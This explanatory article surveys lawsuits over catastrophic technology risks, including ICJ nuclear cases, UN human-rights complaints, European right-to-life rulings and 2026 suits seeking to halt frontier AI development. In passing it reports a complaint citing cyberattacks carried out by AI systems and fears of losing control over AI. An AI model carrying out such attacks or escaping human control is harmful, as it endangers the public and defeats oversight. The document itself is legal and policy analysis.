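# Courts and catastrophic technology risks: lawsuits over nuclear weapons and AI

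## Which courts could act on a catastrophe that has not happened?

In litigation over catastrophic technology risks, claimants use courts to restrain the technologies that pose those risks or to hold someone responsible for them. A catastrophic risk is a chance, often small or disputed, of harm to very large numbers of people, up to human extinction. Claimants have brought such cases over nuclear weapons for decades, and more recently over advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these cases are strategic litigation, in which the claimant wants to change policy or law as well as win.

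On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific republic, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. It accused them of failing to meet their obligations to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm. It wanted the Court to order them to comply within one year of judgment, including by negotiating a disarmament convention, according to the ICJ's press release *The Republic of the Marshall Islands files Applications against nine States* (2014). The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958, but the islanders did not seek compensation, according to a campaigner who supported the cases, writing in Truthout's *The Nuclear Zero Lawsuits*.

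In November 2026 four American nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets officials and some private claimants seek orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. Their complaint cites cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, but the order they want is aimed mainly at future harm. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, told Common Dreams that the court should act before the risks cause "devastating and irreversible harm" (*Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI Systems*).

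### Suing before the harm and suing after it

An ordinary injury lawsuit concerns harm that has already happened. Somebody has died, fallen ill or lost money, and the judge can ask what happened, who did it and how large the loss was. A claimant who sues before any harm occurs must instead prove how probable it is, often from forecasts on which experts disagree. The judge must then decide how much risk is too much. Damages (money paid for a loss) are of little use before the loss occurs, so the claimant needs an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If the forecast is wrong, the injunction will have stopped lawful and perhaps valuable work unnecessarily.

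Those are respectable reasons for courts to wait, and waiting is tolerable for most dangerous products. The manufacturer knows it will have to pay if people get hurt, so it has a reason to take care in advance.

That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows past what the defendant could ever pay. CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. If a court awarded $10 million per death, selling the entire company for $1 trillion would cover 100,000 deaths, and no buyer would pay that much after an accident of that size. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A nuclear war or a comparable AI disaster could leave no functioning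 court, no solvent defendant and no living claimant.

The argument for suing before harm occurs does not extend to every AI accident. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says that insurance may become largely irrelevant if harm reaches a civilisational scale, but that most AI events are likely to be severe without being catastrophic. After a severe event of this kind, courts can still hear claims and compensate victims through damages. The case for suing early is therefore strongest for the most extreme outcomes, for which claimants have the least evidence.

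### Four kinds of forum

The party that sues is the claimant (a plaintiff in American courts, an applicant in international ones), and the party being sued is the defendant or respondent. The merits of a case are the question of whether the defendant broke the law, as opposed to preliminary questions about whether the court should hear the case.

The ICJ decides contentious cases, which are disputes between states that end in a binding judgment. It also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from authorised UN bodies but are not binding in the way a judgment is.

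Individuals can bring complaints against states to human-rights courts and treaty bodies. A treaty body is a committee of experts that monitors a human-rights treaty, and it can hear complaints only against states that have agreed to this. The Human Rights Committee, for example, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. It hears complaints against states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. Another treaty lets children bring complaints that national authorities cannot resolve effectively, and 52 states had ratified it by 2024, according to Child Rights Connect's *Ratification Status*.

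National constitutional and administrative courts review their own government's actions. They can decide, for example, whether a statute is constitutional or whether a regulator stayed within its powers. Ordinary civil courts hear claims about wrongs by private parties, including claims brought by public officials. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

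| Forum | Who may sue | Whom | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, contentious case | A state | Another state that has consented | A binding judgment: a finding of breach, an order to act or stop, reparation |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | An authorised UN organ or agency puts a question | Nobody; there is no defendant | Nothing; it states the law |
| Human-rights court | A person or group claiming to be a victim; sometimes another state | A member state | A binding finding of violation, money, sometimes specific measures |
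| Treaty body | An individual claiming to be a victim | A state that has accepted the complaints procedure | Findings and recommended remedies, without the force of a judgment |
| National constitutional or administrative court | People or groups with a sufficient stake, under national rules | That country's government and regulators | Annulment of a decision, an order to act or decide again, in some countries the striking down of a statute |
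| Ordinary civil court | Injured people, organisations, companies, public officials | Companies and individuals within its reach; governments that have waived immunity | Damages, injunctions, penalties, disclosure of documents |

Of these forums, civil courts are the natural place to sue a company. A human-rights body can deal with an AI developer only indirectly, through a complaint that the state failed in its duty to protect, which requires it to take reasonable steps against threats to life, including those from private companies. Countries divide cases among their courts differently. American federal courts hear both civil claims and challenges to government. The Marshall Islands brought a companion case against the United States in one of them, also in San Francisco, according to Law in Action's *Marshall Islands against 9 Nuclear States*.

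### Which states each forum can reach

The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent by signing a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, by agreeing to a single case, or by making a general declaration that accepts what the Court's Statute calls compulsory jurisdiction. Despite the name, the declaration is voluntary. A state can attach exclusions to it, and is bound only towards other states that have made one.

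In 2014 three nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, had declarations in force accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands had made its own on 24 April 2013, exactly a year before it sued, and India's declaration excluded cases brought by any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier. The Marshall Islands could only invite the other six nuclear-armed states to consent, and none did. Under the Court's rules, such an application does not enter the list of cases until the respondent consents.

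All three states with declarations have since rewritten them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*. The United Kingdom's version of February 2017 excludes any dispute connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, France and China) also consent and join the proceedings. In March 2017, Pakistan excluded all matters related to its national security. In September 2019, India added national security and national defence measures to an older exclusion for armed conflict. A state that wanted to repeat the 2014 cases under these declarations would find it much harder to establish the court's jurisdiction.

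The Optional Protocol has 116 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists only two nuclear-armed states, France and Russia, as parties. States can also leave. Belarus's withdrawal took effect in February 2023.

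The table below shows the position in mid-2026 for the nine nuclear-armed states, including the two leading AI-developing countries, the United States and China, followed by three other states with substantial AI industries. The first column covers only general declarations, each of which has its own further exceptions.

| State | ICJ declaration in force | Individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee | European Court of Human Rights |
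|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but nuclear weapons almost wholly excluded | No | Yes |
| India | Yes, but national security and defence excluded | No | No |
| Pakistan | Yes, but national security excluded | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
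| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes | No |

The European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention on Human Rights in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Russia left that system in 2022. Britain's Labour government is committed to staying, LBC reported in *ECHR members to agree new interpretation of laws for tackling illegal migration*, while the Conservatives and Reform UK have both said they would pull out.

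Even when a state has joined a human-rights treaty, people outside its jurisdiction may be unable to bring a claim under it. In 2026 the English Court of Appeal held that a woman living in the United Arab Emirates could not use the Convention to challenge sex discrimination in British nationality law, because she was outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction. Howarth (2026), in *When a nationality decision is beyond the Convention's reach*, calls the ruling a clear restatement of the Convention's territorial limits. France attached a similar condition when it joined the Optional Protocol, which it reads as covering people subject to French jurisdiction. Under such limits, the people a state targets with nuclear missiles would struggle most to bring a human-rights claim against it, because they live abroad.

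For the United States and China, every entry in the table is "no". That leaves their own courts and possibly an ICJ advisory opinion, which needs no state's consent but is not binding as a judgment would be. Courts elsewhere are a poor substitute, since a foreign government can usually claim immunity for its military and regulatory decisions. Companies have no such immunity, and a civil court can often hear a claim against a foreign developer that does business in its territory, though enforcing an order against work done in another country is harder. A San Francisco judge could freeze model development at the five companies in the nonprofits' suit, but the order would not stop a competitor in China.

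### The hurdles, in the order a claim meets them

1. Jurisdiction is the court's legal power over this defendant and this kind of dispute. In some human-rights cases it also depends on where the claimant is.
2. Standing is the requirement that the claimant have a sufficient personal or legal stake to bring the case. Before human-rights courts and committees it takes the form of victim status: the applicant must be affected by the alleged violation. The nonprofits in San Francisco argue that the AI companies' conduct has forced them to divert resources from other planned work.
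3. Justiciability is whether the question is one that a court can and should decide. American courts apply a political question doctrine, under which some matters belong to Congress or the president.
4. Duty is a legal obligation that binds the defendant. It may come from a treaty, a constitution, a statute or judge-made law.
5. Breach is conduct that falls short of the duty. Where the harm lies in the future, the argument is usually about whether the defendant's precautions match the risk.
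6. Causation is the link between the breach and the harm, or, before any harm, between the defendant's conduct and the danger.
7. Remedy is what the court can order, and whether the order would do any good. American courts ask part of this question early, as redressability: the order sought must probably reduce the claimant's injury.

Courts do not always keep to this sequence. A judge hearing an urgent request for a temporary injunction has to take an early view of several of these questions at once. But courts usually decide the first three questions before the others, and a claim can fail on any of them without a ruling on whether the defendant did anything wrong. The ICJ dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases in October 2016 without considering the merits, as the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy notes on its page about the litigation.

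A claim with no single fatal weakness can still be unlikely to succeed, because the claimant has to clear every hurdle. If a claim had an independent 70 per cent chance at each of the seven hurdles, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time (0.7⁷). This figure is only an illustration, since real hurdles are not independent and nobody knows the true percentages.

### What counts as accountability

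Here, accountability means any of four results: a court declares that a state or company has a duty, orders it to change its conduct, makes it pay compensation, or forces the disclosure of facts.

An advisory opinion can declare a duty without compelling anyone to fulfill it, and a company can pay damages and carry on as before. The Marshall Islands and the San Francisco nonprofits both asked courts to order the defendants to change their conduct. Such an order is the most direct way for a court to reduce a risk, but also the most intrusive for a government or business.

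Forced disclosure gets less attention than the other three, but it may matter a good deal for AI. The nonprofits' complaint relies on executives' public statements. *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, a CBS News article, quotes one of them, a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, could uncover internal test results and safety discussions that outsiders have never seen. A claimant can obtain this evidence and still lose at trial. But defendants usually ask for dismissal before discovery is complete, and often before it begins, so a claimant who fails on jurisdiction or standing may get none of the four.

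## What have international bodies ruled about nuclear weapons?

Most international cases over nuclear weapons have failed at those early hurdles. States brought the subject to the ICJ in 1973, 1995 and 2014, but the Court has never decided in a binding judgment whether any state's nuclear weapons or tests broke the law. It has addressed the substance only once, in a 1996 advisory opinion. The Human Rights Committee has also rejected individual complaints without reaching the merits. In 2018, however, the Committee took a stronger position against nuclear weapons than the ICJ has, in a non-binding general statement.

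### The Nuclear Tests cases, 1973 to 1995

France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Its main test site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Australia argued that fall-out landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that all peoples had a right to be free from atmospheric tests.

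France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction, because the declaration by which France had accepted it excluded disputes about national defence. Australia relied instead on a 1928 treaty, the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, which France regarded as defunct. France did not attend the hearings.

Australia and New Zealand both asked for France's nuclear tests to stop while their cases went on, and both largely got the orders they wanted. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), the judges voted eight to six that France should avoid tests that deposited radioactive fall-out on Australian territory. New Zealand's matching order also covered the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, according to the court's *Summaries of Judgments*.

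Australia and France disagreed about whether the fall-out was dangerous. France pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisory committee had repeatedly concluded that it posed no danger to Australians' health. The judges did not try to settle this question, and found only that the evidence did not rule out that Australia could later prove irreparable damage.

That is a low threshold, which helps anyone suing over an uncertain risk. But it applied only to an interim order, and Australia was complaining about radioactive fallout that it said was already landing on its soil. The order also did not stop France from carrying out more atmospheric tests in mid-1973 and mid-1974, which Australia called a deliberate breach. The Court did not settle until 2001, in an unrelated case, that its interim orders bind the parties.

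France changed its public position on atmospheric nuclear tests during 1974. In July its president told a press conference that the current round would be the last. In September its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France was ready to test underground, and in October its defence minister twice said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

In its final judgment, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements were legally binding. A state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to. Other states need not accept the promise or offer anything in return, because they may rely on it in good faith. The court reasoned that Australia had sued to end atmospheric testing and France now had a legal duty to end it, so there was no longer a dispute. By nine votes to six, it held that Australia's claim "no longer has any object". New Zealand's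 case ended the same way.

Australia did not think it had won. Its attorney-general had told the Senate that France still reserved the right to test in the atmosphere. Four dissenting judges objected that the majority had rewritten Australia's claim. Australia had asked for both a declaration that further atmospheric tests were unlawful and an order to stop them, and it had described the declaration as its main request. The text of Australia's application supports the dissenters more than the majority. Australia had also said that it would not need the order if France undertook to stop testing once the court declared the tests unlawful.

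The Court held only that France had to keep its own promise. This was a form of accountability, since France now had a legal duty that it had previously denied. But the judges did not decide whether France's earlier tests had broken the law. A declaration that atmospheric tests were unlawful could have served as a precedent against any nuclear-armed state.

The judges added that the claimants could come back if the basis of the judgment changed. New Zealand tried this in August 1995, after France announced a final series of eight underground tests. It argued that its original claim had covered contamination from any kind of nuclear test, and that scientific evidence now showed some contamination of the sea from underground testing. It also argued that the precautionary principle required France to carry out an environmental impact assessment and show that the tests would be safe before going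 ahead. If the judges had accepted that argument, New Zealand would not have had to prove that the tests were dangerous.

In *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the International Court of Justice voted twelve to three to dismiss New Zealand's challenge to French underground nuclear tests, without ruling on whether the tests were lawful. The court said its 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, which France had kept. New Zealand could not bring a new case without France's consent, because France had renounced the General Act, a treaty accepting the court's jurisdiction, in January 1974. The court also dismissed requests to join the case from Australia and four Pacific island states, including the Marshall Islands. Kelly, reporting for Reuters, quoted New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, as saying the decision was made "on purely technical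 grounds".

### The advisory opinion of 1996

The next attempt sought an advisory opinion, which no nuclear-armed state could block by refusing consent. The idea came from the World Court Project, a campaign whose leaders included the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, according to Peace and Health Blog's *advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). The World Health Organization was the first to put a question to the Court, in 1993. The judges refused to answer it, ruling that the legality of a weapon, unlike its health effects, lay outside the agency's work. But the UN General Assembly may ask about any legal question, and in December 1994 it asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

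The United States, Britain, France and several other governments urged the International Court of Justice not to reply. They called the question vague and abstract, and warned that an answer might undermine disarmament talks. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court responded that advisory opinions are meant to give legal advice to UN bodies, so they don't require a specific dispute between states. It also said it could not tell whether an opinion would help or harm negotiations.

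Some states argued that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing. Others replied that the Covenant protected people in peacetime and was never meant to regulate nuclear weapons. The judges accepted part of each argument. They held that people keep their right to life in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specialised set of rules, determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. A claimant who relies on the right to life in wartime must therefore still show that using the weapon would break the law of armed conflict.

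Two principles of that law were central. Armed forces must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The nuclear-armed states that took part did not deny that these principles apply to nuclear weapons, but they disputed that every use would violate them. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area might kill comparatively few civilians. Opponents answered that nobody can confine the blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear explosion to a military target.

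The Court endorsed neither position. None of the states that defended limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. But the judges also felt unable to conclude that every possible use would break the law of armed conflict, though they thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with it. They took into account each state's right to defend itself when its survival is at stake, and the long-standing policy of nuclear deterrence.

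Their formal answer had six parts. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces it with the votes.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| No treaty or custom comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11–3 |
| A nuclear threat or attack that breaches the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful | 14–0 |
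| Any threat or use must also be compatible with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| Threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's very survival is at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
| States must pursue in good faith, and conclude, negotiations on nuclear disarmament | 14–0 |

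The paragraph on which the judges tied combined a general finding of illegality with an admission of uncertainty, and they had to accept or reject the two together. Three of the seven who voted against it, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, did so because they considered nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Others, including Judge Higgins, objected that the Court had avoided the question. The tie therefore does not mean that half of the judges thought nuclear weapons lawful.

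Opponents of nuclear weapons can cite the word "generally", while a nuclear-armed state can reply that it would use them only if its survival were at stake. The judges did not define an extreme circumstance or decide whether a state could use nuclear weapons to save an ally. Their answer also predates the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and has been in force since 2021. The treaty binds only the states that have joined, and no nuclear-armed state has.

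The finding on disarmament is also odd, because the General Assembly had not asked about disarmament. The judges raised it themselves because they had concluded that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end the uncertainty they had just described. They started from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which each party undertakes to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. They read this as a duty to achieve disarmament, not merely to negotiate. That reading goes further than the article's wording and raises a difficulty, since no state can conclude a treaty by itself. It is also somewhat unclear who has the duty, because the judges' reasoning referred to the parties to the NPT but their finding was not limited to them.

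### The Marshall Islands' cases, 2014 to 2016

The Marshall Islands tried to turn that unanimous finding into a binding judgment. It accused the United Kingdom of breaking Article VI and customary international law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding. It said Britain had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations, had opposed other states' efforts to start them, and was improving its nuclear forces with the intention of keeping them indefinitely. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them depended on customary law alone. A ruling on those claims would have settled whether the duty to disarm extends to nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

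Britain raised five preliminary objections to the Marshall Islands' lawsuit. It argued, for instance, that the case could not go ahead without the other nuclear-armed states, whose interests were also at stake, and that a judgment would have no practical consequence. In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice addressed only Britain's objection that the two states had no dispute when the Marshall Islands sued.

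The ICJ has long required a dispute before it can decide a contentious case, which means the parties must hold clearly opposite views about whether one of them has met its obligations. The majority added that the respondent must have been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its views. It cited earlier decisions for this test, including two from 2011 and 2016, but critics regarded the test as new.

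The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their disarmament efforts, which the majority treated as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this insufficient too, because Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the speaker had not identified any specific wrongdoing by Britain.

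The majority also found that the two countries' voting records did not establish a dispute. In December 2013 the Marshall Islands had voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and Britain had voted against it. The majority reasoned that such resolutions contain many separate propositions, so a vote on the whole text does not reveal a state's view on each. They said the lawsuit itself could not create the dispute either, because Britain would then have had no opportunity to respond before being sued.

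The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham broke the tie in Britain's favour with his casting vote. India and Pakistan won their cases nine to seven because Vice-President Yusuf sided with them but not with Britain. He thought Britain's record of voting against disarmament resolutions showed that there was a dispute, whereas India and Pakistan had voted for negotiations.

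The dissenting judges replied that the Court had always treated the existence of a dispute as an objective fact. They said earlier judges had considered a respondent's awareness as evidence of a dispute but had not required it. They also accused the majority of excessive formalism, because a claimant could fix the defect by sending a letter and filing the same case again. Judge Crawford argued that many states had long been in dispute over nuclear disarmament, and that the Marshall Islands had taken a side before suing.

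Academic and professional reactions varied. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, accused the Court of bowing to the nuclear-weapon states and saw the same reluctance in its 1974 ruling. The ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017) called the approach "expectedly conservative" and consistent with the Court's earlier statements. The majority's concern for fairness was reasonable but carried little weight on these facts, because by the hearings in March 2016 Britain had had almost two years to respond to the accusation and was still contesting the case.

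The result might have been different if the Marshall Islands had sent Britain a single diplomatic note before April 2014. The Court pointed out that British officials had even visited the Marshall Islands before the lawsuit. Britain later rewrote its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second attempt much harder.

Judge Tomka agreed with the dissenters that a dispute existed but still voted to end the case, for a reason that a diplomatic note would not have resolved. In his view, the Court could not judge one state's failure to negotiate disarmament without examining the conduct of the other nuclear-armed states, which were not before it. Whether Britain negotiated in good faith depends partly on what Russia, the United States and others were willing to discuss, and the Court cannot make them take part in the case.

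### Complaints to the Human Rights Committee

For individuals who complain to the Human Rights Committee about nuclear weapons, the main obstacle has been victim status.

In *E.W. and others v. the Netherlands*, decided in 1993, more than 6,000 Dutch citizens complained that their government was preparing to host American cruise missiles, which they said endangered their right to life under Article 6 of the Covenant. The deployment never took place because the superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate missiles of this type, but other nuclear weapons remained in the country. The Committee ruled the complaint inadmissible. It held that a person is a victim only if the state has already harmed their enjoyment of a right or such harm is imminent, and that neither the preparations nor the weapons already in the country met that standard. The Committee also remarked that the complaints procedure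 was not meant for public debate about matters such as disarmament.

*Bordes and Temeharo v. France* involved a more concrete danger. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo lived in French Polynesia, where France began its last series of underground tests in September 1995, the same month New Zealand lost at the ICJ. They argued that the explosions threatened their lives through radioactive contamination, and that further damage to the rock of the atolls would make a catastrophic accident more likely. In July 1996 the Committee declared this complaint inadmissible as well. It found that the two had not shown a real threat to themselves. It noted that scientists disagreed sharply about the risk of a catastrophic accident, and said it could not determine who was right.

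The ICJ, in its interim orders of 1973, and the Committee both faced conflicting scientific evidence about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The uncertainty helped Australia at the ICJ because the judges asked whether the evidence excluded serious damage. The Committee instead asked whether the complainants had substantiated the threat, and they lost because the evidence was uncertain. The difference is partly because an interim order is provisional, but disputed science will usually produce opposite results under the two standards.

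A requirement of individual and imminent harm is also a poor fit for nuclear risk. If nuclear war has a small chance of happening each year, nobody can show that it is imminent, and the danger is not individual because everybody in the country shares it. Waiting until an attack is imminent would leave no time to file a complaint.

### General Comment 36

The Committee also publishes general comments, which set out how it interprets the Covenant for all the states that have joined. It can issue these without a complaint from a victim. In 1984 it called the testing, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life, and said that states should prohibit them. It repeated part of that warning when it rejected the complaint in *Bordes and Temeharo*.

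In General Comment 36, adopted in October 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee said that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear weapons in particular, "is incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may be an international crime. PNND's *new developments since the icj ao*, a presentation from a network of parliamentarians who support nuclear disarmament, lists this passage among the legal changes since 1996. The Committee also said that states must refrain from developing, testing, acquiring and using such weapons, destroy their stockpiles and guard against accidental use. They must also pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and compensate people whose right to life has been harmed by the weapons' testing or use.

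The Committee made no exception for extreme self-defence, which the ICJ had left open, but its position is compatible with much of the ICJ's reasoning. Elsewhere in the comment, it accepted that killing in accordance with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary. Its conclusion about nuclear weapons therefore depends on the premise that they are indiscriminate and destroy life on a catastrophic scale. A government could dispute that premise for a low-yield weapon used at sea, as Britain did in 1995. The Committee also qualified the duties to stop developing weapons and destroy stockpiles, saying that states must perform them in accordance with their international obligations. A nuclear-armed state can argue that this wording creates no duty to disarm beyond those it already has.

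General comments do not bind states as a treaty or a judgment would, but they have influence. The Committee applies them when it examines complaints and reviews states' reports, and national courts sometimes rely on them. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ said it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretations of the Covenant.

Nuclear-armed states objected when the Committee circulated a draft. The United States argued that the law of armed conflict governs the conduct of hostilities and that the Committee cannot issue binding interpretations. Britain and France also opposed the passage on nuclear weapons. These objections weaken any claim that the comment reflects customary law, which depends on what states do and accept as law. They do not show that the Committee misread the Covenant. The strongest argument that it did is the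 ICJ's refusal in 1996 to find nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

The comment would help a future complainant more on the merits than on admissibility. Complainants would still need victim status, so a new group like the one in *E.W.* would have to show that the danger to its members was imminent. However, the comment may help people outside the respondent state, because the Committee said that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its military activities affect them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. France and Russia accept individual complaints, as do the Netherlands and several other European countries that host American nuclear weapons.

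The Committee also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It was concerned that such weapons lack human compassion and judgment, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible for what they do. It took a less absolute position than it had on nuclear weapons, concluding that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they have established that the use would comply with the right to life and other international law. The government that wants the weapon therefore has to justify it, much as New Zealand had tried to make France prove that its tests were safe.

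## Does the state's duty to protect life cover uncertain catastrophes?

European human-rights law requires governments to protect people from dangerous private activities, even when scientists cannot say exactly how much harm those activities do. It is much less clear that the duty extends to a catastrophe that may never happen. The most developed law on this question comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court relies on Article 2 of the European Convention, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life and which the court has interpreted to include health and well-being. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of the right to life in General Comment 36.

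### From a known gunman to a dangerous industry

In March 1988 a London schoolteacher named Paget-Lewis, who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police had ignored months of warnings. Later cases start from the test that the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Osman v. The United Kingdom* in October 1998. Under that test, a state breaches its duty to protect life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable measures that might have averted it.

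The judges rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach the duty. But they also said the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities, who have to set priorities and cannot predict how people will behave. The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim. They listed several things the police could have done, such as searching the teacher's home, but the judges found no moment at which the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger.

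Taken literally, this test would exclude almost every catastrophic risk, much as the Human Rights Committee's requirement of imminent harm does. The European court has not applied it so literally to hazardous industries. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, which buried a nearby slum in 1993 and killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Two years before the explosion, an expert report had warned the authorities about the methane. The court found Turkey responsible. It was enough that the authorities should have known of the danger to people living near the tip and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost by installing a gas-extraction system.

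The judges also described a broader duty that applies before any emergency. A state must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, with rules suited to the level of risk. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and the public must be able to find out about the danger. This duty to regulate is more useful to someone worried about a new technology than the duty to rescue particular people, because the state owes it before anyone can say who might die. However, Öneryıldız sued after the explosion, so the judges did not have to decide how probable a disaster must be before the duty arises.

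### Toxic waste and scientific uncertainty

For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the countryside around Naples. The area, known as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), contains 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people. When residents complained that Italy had failed to protect their lives, the government replied that scientists had not shown that the pollution caused any particular applicant's disease.

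In the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), seven judges ruled that the residents did not need to prove such a link. Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission had reported rising cancer rates. The judges accepted that the risk to life was serious, genuine and ascertainable, and considered it imminent because the applicants had lived for years in municipalities that the state had listed as polluted.

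The court's reasoning on uncertainty is the part of the judgment most useful to people worried about a new technology. The court reasoned that one of the state's main duties is to investigate a suspected danger and assess how serious it is. If a lack of scientific certainty cancelled the duty, a government could avoid responsibility by failing to do the research. Italy should therefore have mapped the contamination, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents what it knew. Instead, it kept an informer's 1997 testimony to parliament about the systematic burial of waste as a state secret until 2013.

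FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes the case as the first in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life over environmental pollution. According to the court's *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), Italy must draw up a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final.

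The uncertainty in Campania, though, was only about how much harm the pollution had done to particular people. Dioxins and heavy metals are known to be harmful, and people had been living among them for decades. By contrast, experts disagree about whether nuclear war or a loss of control over AI will happen at all. The judges also tied their conclusion to the circumstances of the case, including how long the authorities had known of the danger.

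### Living next to a nuclear power station

Two earlier Swiss cases come closer to that second kind of uncertainty. In the first, ten people living four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station opposed an extension of its operating licence. They said the station had serious construction defects that made an accident unusually likely. The government rejected their objections, and Swiss law gave them no appeal to a court. They complained under Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees access to a court in disputes about a person's civil rights.

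The residents lost by twelve votes to eight in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). The majority held that they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. It therefore found the connection between the licence and their physical safety "too tenuous and remote" for Article 6 to apply.

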